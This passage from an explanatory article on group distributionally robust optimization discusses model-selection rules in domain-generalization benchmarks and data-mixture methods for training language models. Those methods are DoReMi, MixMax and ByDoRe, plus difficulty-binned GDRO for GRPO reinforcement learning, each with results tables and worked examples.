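| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The first rule assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. The second assumes that all the domains are random draws from some larger population, and it requires training a model for every domain left out, each on less data than the final model will have. The third rule is a form of cheating because it uses the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only to show how much a better selection rule might help, and they limited it to one look at the test domain per setting.

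On Coloured MNIST, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points when models are selected using the test domain, but the lead disappears when they are selected by accuracy on the training domains. This second rule favours the wrong model because a model that uses colour gets 80% to 90% on the training domains, while one that uses shape gets at most 75%. Krueger and colleagues' method also loses its lead under this rule, averaging 52.1% over the three possible test domains against ERM's 52.0%.

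Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also used the first rule, and their method still reached 76.0%. A model that relied on colour would have been selected, so their search probably produced few such models or none. Using this rule makes the result more convincing than tuning on the test domain would, although this dataset suits their assumptions unusually well.

Group DRO trailed ERM in DomainBed under all three model-selection rules, so poor selection doesn't explain its results. It also trailed ERM in WILDS, where Koh and colleagues chose settings on a third set of domains, such as cameras that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. Tests on groups seen in training avoid most of the selection problem, because researchers have validation examples from the same groups.

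## What has it done for training language models?

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to choose the mix of text for training a large language model. The model trained with group DRO was then discarded, and the large model was trained on the mix in the ordinary way. In the main test, the large model matched an ordinary one after 2.6 times fewer training steps. A later comparison found a smaller benefit. The convergence theory doesn't cover using the learned mix to train a new model.

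### From a small proxy to a large model

Their main dataset was The Pile, 800 gigabytes of text in 22 domains such as web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the dataset's default mixture.
2. Train a proxy of the same size with group DRO on excess loss, which here is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. Each batch draws equally from all the domains. A Hedge step with η_q = 1 updates the mixture, 0.1% of equal weights goes back in, and the proxy then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.
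3. Average the mixture weights over the whole run.
4. Train a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way, drawing text from each domain in proportion to the averaged weights.

The reference model is essential. When Xie and colleagues ran the method on raw loss with 280-million-parameter models, the model trained on the resulting mixture did worse on all 22 domains than the one trained on the default mixture.

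The algorithm sets negative excess losses to zero token by token before averaging, so the average the adversary uses can exceed the true excess loss. Suppose the proxy and the reference are equally good on two domains. On the first, the proxy's loss is 0.5 above the reference's on half the tokens and 0.5 below it on the other half. On the second, the differences are 0.1 instead of 0.5. The true excess loss is zero on both domains, but the clipped averages are 0.25 and 0.05, so the adversary moves weight to the first.

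The learned mixture raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. It passed the ordinary model's final accuracy within 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation of a full run of the large model, so reaching that accuracy took about 2.2 times less computation in total.

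The size of the benefit depended heavily on the proxy. The table shows results for the large model, with loss averaged per token.

| Proxy size | Average accuracy (%) | Loss on the worst domain | Average loss over domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy, default mixture | 20.03 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 21.11 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 22.51 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 26.56 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
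| 1 billion | 22.35 | 1.58 | 1.54 |

The 280-million-parameter proxy gave a gain of 6.5 points, while the other three gave between 1.1 and 2.5. With the best proxy, the worst-domain loss fell by 0.25 and the average loss by 0.24, so the benefit was not specific to the worst domain.

The model improved on all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their data. The share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, or from about 11 billion tokens to under 400 million, yet the loss on them fell from 1.64 to 1.38. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples. They illustrate this with three artificial domains that use the same three words. The first always produces the same word, the second produces the words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces all three equally often. A model that starts with equal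 probabilities needs no data from the third domain, so moving that domain's share to the other two improves the model on them without making it worse on the third. In a simulation, DoReMi gave the domains shares of 39%, 61% and 0%. Scientific papers are not obviously at either extreme, so on The Pile much of the improvement probably came from what the model learned on other text.

On the GLaM dataset, which has only eight domains, one run of DoReMi did about as well as weighting the domains equally. A second run, with a reference model trained on the first run's mixture, matched the performance of weights that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

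### Why the robust model was worse

The proxy is the model that group DRO trains, so it should have the lowest worst-domain loss. Xie and colleagues compared it with ordinary models of the same size, trained on either the default mixture or the learned one.

| Model size | Default mixture, worst loss | Proxy, worst loss | Retrained on learned mixture, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
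| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At 510 million parameters and above, the proxy model did worse than an ordinarily trained model on every domain, so group DRO did not produce a robust language model here.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is weighting the losses instead of changing how often each domain is sampled. Weighting can sharply reduce the effective sample size from the section on fresh data. A batch of 512 examples contains about 23 from each domain. Under the final mixture, the 23 from Pile-CC would carry 61% of the weight, and the batch would be equivalent to only about 60 equally weighted examples. Drawing the batch according to the mixture keeps the effective sample size at 512.

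Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, using a different method for choosing the mixture. Sampling each batch in the chosen proportions gave a much lower validation loss than sampling the domains equally and weighting their losses.

### When retraining on the mixture is justified

The convergence theorem for convex risks applies to the averaged parameters w̄ and the averaged mixture q̄ as a pair. DoReMi keeps only q̄ and trains a new model on data sampled according to it, so the theorem does not bound that model's worst-domain loss.

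Training on the hardest mixture can produce a poor model, as in the straight-line example with losses (1+w)/2 and (1−w)/2. The hardest mixture gives each domain half the weight, which makes the weighted loss 0.5 for every w. Training could return w = 1, where the first domain's loss is 1, the highest possible. A slight error in the mixture can also lead to this loss. With 51% of the weight on the first domain, the only minimum is at w = −1, where the second domain's loss is 1.

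The problem disappears when the weighted risk is strongly convex. Suppose the pair (w̄, q̄) has a duality gap of ε, and the weighted risk at q̄ curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Let ŵ be the model that minimises this risk, and let G again be an upper bound on the length of each domain's gradient.

1. The loss of w̄ at q̄ is no higher than its loss at the worst mixture, so it exceeds the lowest loss at q̄ by at most ε.
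2. Moving a distance r from ŵ raises the loss at q̄ by at least μr²/2. For w̄ this rise is no more than ε, so w̄ and ŵ are at most √(2ε/μ) apart.
3. Over that distance, no domain's risk can change by more than G√(2ε/μ). The worst risk at ŵ is therefore within ε + G√(2ε/μ) of the best achievable.

In the quadratic example, where μ = G = 2, a gap of 0.0001 guarantees that the retrained model is within about 0.02 of the optimum. The square root makes this guarantee much weaker than the one for w̄. It also doesn't apply to neural networks, which lack the required curvature.

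In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) justify retraining in another way, by letting the predictor be any function with bounded outputs instead of a network with particular parameters. They assume the loss is bounded and convex in the prediction. Then at least one of the best predictors for the hardest mixture also solves group DRO. If there is only one best predictor, perfect retraining must find it. Cross-entropy and squared error normally give only one best predictor because they are strictly convex in the prediction, unlike the straight-line loss.

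For example, suppose there is one input, and its label is 1 with probability 0.9 in domain A and 0.2 in domain B. The hardest mixture takes 3/7 of its data from A. Label 1 then has a probability of 0.5, which makes the label as unpredictable as possible. A predictor trained on this mixture has a cross-entropy of 0.693 on both domains. Training on equal amounts of data from A and B gives label 1 a predicted probability of 0.55, with losses of 0.618 on A and 0.758 on B.

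The best predictor is unique only on inputs that the mixture covers. If the hardest mixture gives no weight to a domain, nothing determines the predictions on inputs found only in that domain.

Thudi and Maddison's formula for the best predictor also suggests that this theory explains little about pre-training. Write p_i(x) for how likely domain i is to produce input x, and f_i for the best predictor on that domain alone. Under mixture weights q, the best prediction at x is

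Σ q_i p_i(x) f_i(x) / Σ q_i p_i(x)

If only one domain can produce x, the weights cancel and the prediction is f_i(x) for any positive q_i. A few lines are often enough to tell computer code from a court judgment, so with unlimited data and a perfect model, the mixture would hardly matter. The mixture matters in practice because data, model size and training time are limited, while the theorem assumes there are no such limits.

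The difference between the proxies' weights is another sign that the theorem doesn't describe the proxies. For cross-entropy, the lowest achievable loss is a concave function of the mixture, even after subtracting fixed reference losses, so it can't have several separate peaks. Yet the 280-million-parameter proxy put 61% of the weight on Pile-CC and 10% on OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages, while the 1-billion-parameter proxy put 12% on Pile-CC and 33% on OpenWebText2. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several local optima.

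MixMax trains one model per domain, combines them with the formula above, and searches for the mixture on which the combined predictor has the highest loss. With XGBoost, a decision-tree method, it improved accuracy by a relative 2.3% to 5.9% over balancing the data, on versions of two tabular datasets with moderate differences in label frequency. The experiments tested transformers, the architecture used in language models, only on synthetic sequences.

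### Updating the mixture while the final model trains

Sheared LLaMA, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, avoids retraining because its developers adjusted the domain proportions with a Hedge-like rule while training the final model. This removes the gap between proxy and final model, but the result is the last iterate of a non-convex game, which the averaging theorem doesn't cover either.

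Cao and colleagues, whose single-neuron theorem appeared earlier, tested their own update by continuing to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, an open collection of text. They replaced only the mixture rule, with one that combines their extrapolated weights with a relative-entropy penalty. They measured average accuracy on 11 tasks at several points in training and describe the results as promising but preliminary. The rule introduces extrapolation and the penalty together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Average task accuracy also doesn't show whether the worst domain improved.

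### Replacing the worst case with a validation loss

Many newer methods look for the mixture that should give the lowest loss on selected validation text. Yuan and colleagues describe several that train small models on different mixtures or domains, fit a formula that predicts validation loss from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. RegMix relies on the assumption that mixtures rank in the same order at small and large scales, while AutoScale extrapolates with scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as data increase. Both assumptions can fail. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, the ranking of domains reversed when they used ten times as much data.

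They object to DoReMi's instability and computing demands more than to its worst-case goal. They plotted its mixture weights during training and found large oscillations, which they attribute to noisy losses. A language model usually sees each text only once, so the noise doesn't average out over repeated passes. They argue that DoReMi may therefore have to process much of the dataset before its average weights settle. Xie and colleagues, however, reported that the smoothed weights changed quickly at first and were fairly stable after 50,000 of the 200,000 steps.

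Yuan and colleagues' remedy, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single mixture:

1. Measure the proxy's current loss on a small batch from each domain.
2. Feed these losses to a small network, which outputs the settings of a random distribution over mixtures (a Dirichlet distribution whose own parameters are random).
3. Draw a mixture, sample a batch in those proportions, and update the proxy.
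4. Adjust the small network so that its average mixture lowers the proxy's validation loss, with a penalty for straying too far from a uniform distribution over all mixtures.

The method returns the average mixture. To test it, Yuan and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and measured their average accuracy on 13 tasks. The first test used 17 domains of The Pile, and the second used only code from GitHub and emails from Enron.

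| Method | 17 domains (%) | Code and emails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by people | 45.75 | 37.72 |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83 | – |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 38.18 |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 33.15 |
| AutoScale | 46.15 | 35.45 |
| MDE, which combines models trained on single domains | 45.47 | 35.72 |
| ByDoRe | 48.50 | 38.35 |

DoReMi scored 2.2 points higher than the weights chosen by people, which supports the original finding, though the gain was smaller and the tasks were different. But it scored only 0.1 points higher than training on web pages alone. Its weights for Pile-CC and Wikipedia, 0.61 and 0.07, match the published ones, so this test probably reused the published mixture instead of running the search again.

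ByDoRe's lead over DoReMi is also small, at 0.6 and 0.2 points, and a second training run might reverse it. Its clearer advantage is that its search took less computation, about 1/87 of DoReMi's in the first test by Yuan and colleagues' count.

The oscillations are weaker evidence against DoReMi than they look. Min-max training can cycle even without noise, which is why the theory uses averages, and weights that change smoothly can still end at a bad mixture. Methods without an adversary can oscillate too. When Yuan and colleagues removed the random distribution from their method, its weights also oscillated, and nearly all the weight ended up on Pile-CC, the source of the validation text.

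That last result shows the risk of the new goal. ByDoRe's validation text came only from Pile-CC, so its objective doesn't directly protect the other domains. This is reasonable if the validation text represents the model's intended use. DoReMi doesn't target a particular validation text, which suits a developer who doesn't know how the model will be used or worries about overfitting to a few benchmarks.

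### Difficulty bins in reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for attempts at the same problem, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

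Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) added group DRO to this method in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their groups are ten difficulty bins, based on how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeded in recent rounds, so problems change bins as the model improves. They tested two adversaries separately.

The first, Prompt-GDRO, changes how much each bin counts. It keeps a running average of each bin's loss, multiplies the average by 0.65 and takes the exponential. It then multiplies the scores of all attempts in that bin by the result, capped at 15. A correction for each bin's share of the batch keeps common bins from dominating.

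The second, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12 while keeping the average at 4. If the gradient from one attempt in bin b has noise variance v_b, averaging over n_b attempts reduces it to about v_b/n_b, and the best allocation under a fixed budget makes n_b proportional to √v_b. Suppose two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9. The best allocation is 2 attempts in the first and 6 in the second, which gives an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for 4 attempts in each. Panaganti and colleagues call this controller an adversary too, but it is meant to help the model learn, not to find the mixture with the highest loss.

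They trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base, an open model, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

The gains of 5 to 7 points are consistent across model sizes, although the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which may inflate the results for all three methods. The average number of attempts stayed the same, but the extra bookkeeping took time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes the scores took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, up from 0.04.

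The theorem for Prompt-GDRO uses the earlier regret argument, which assumes convex, non-negative losses and a bounded set of parameters. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks trained with GRPO don't meet these assumptions and present the theorem as an idealised way to understand the method. The theorem also assumes fixed groups, although the bins change during training, and it applies to the averaged parameters, while the reported models are single checkpoints.

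Another weakness is that a high loss need not mean a hard problem. The paper defines a problem's loss as minus the average score of its attempts, plus a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO scores average zero on every problem by construction, so until the model changes after making the attempts, the main part of the loss is zero whether the model always solves the problem or always fails it. In the paper's summary of late training, Prompt-GDRO put the most weight on bins with success rates of 60% to 90%, not on the hardest bin.

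Concentrating on problems within reach may help the model learn, but it is closer to a curriculum than to protecting the worst group. Bins based on success can't measure that protection, because a problem leaves the lowest bin as soon as the model starts solving it. A small study on the MATH problem set gives more direct evidence. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.
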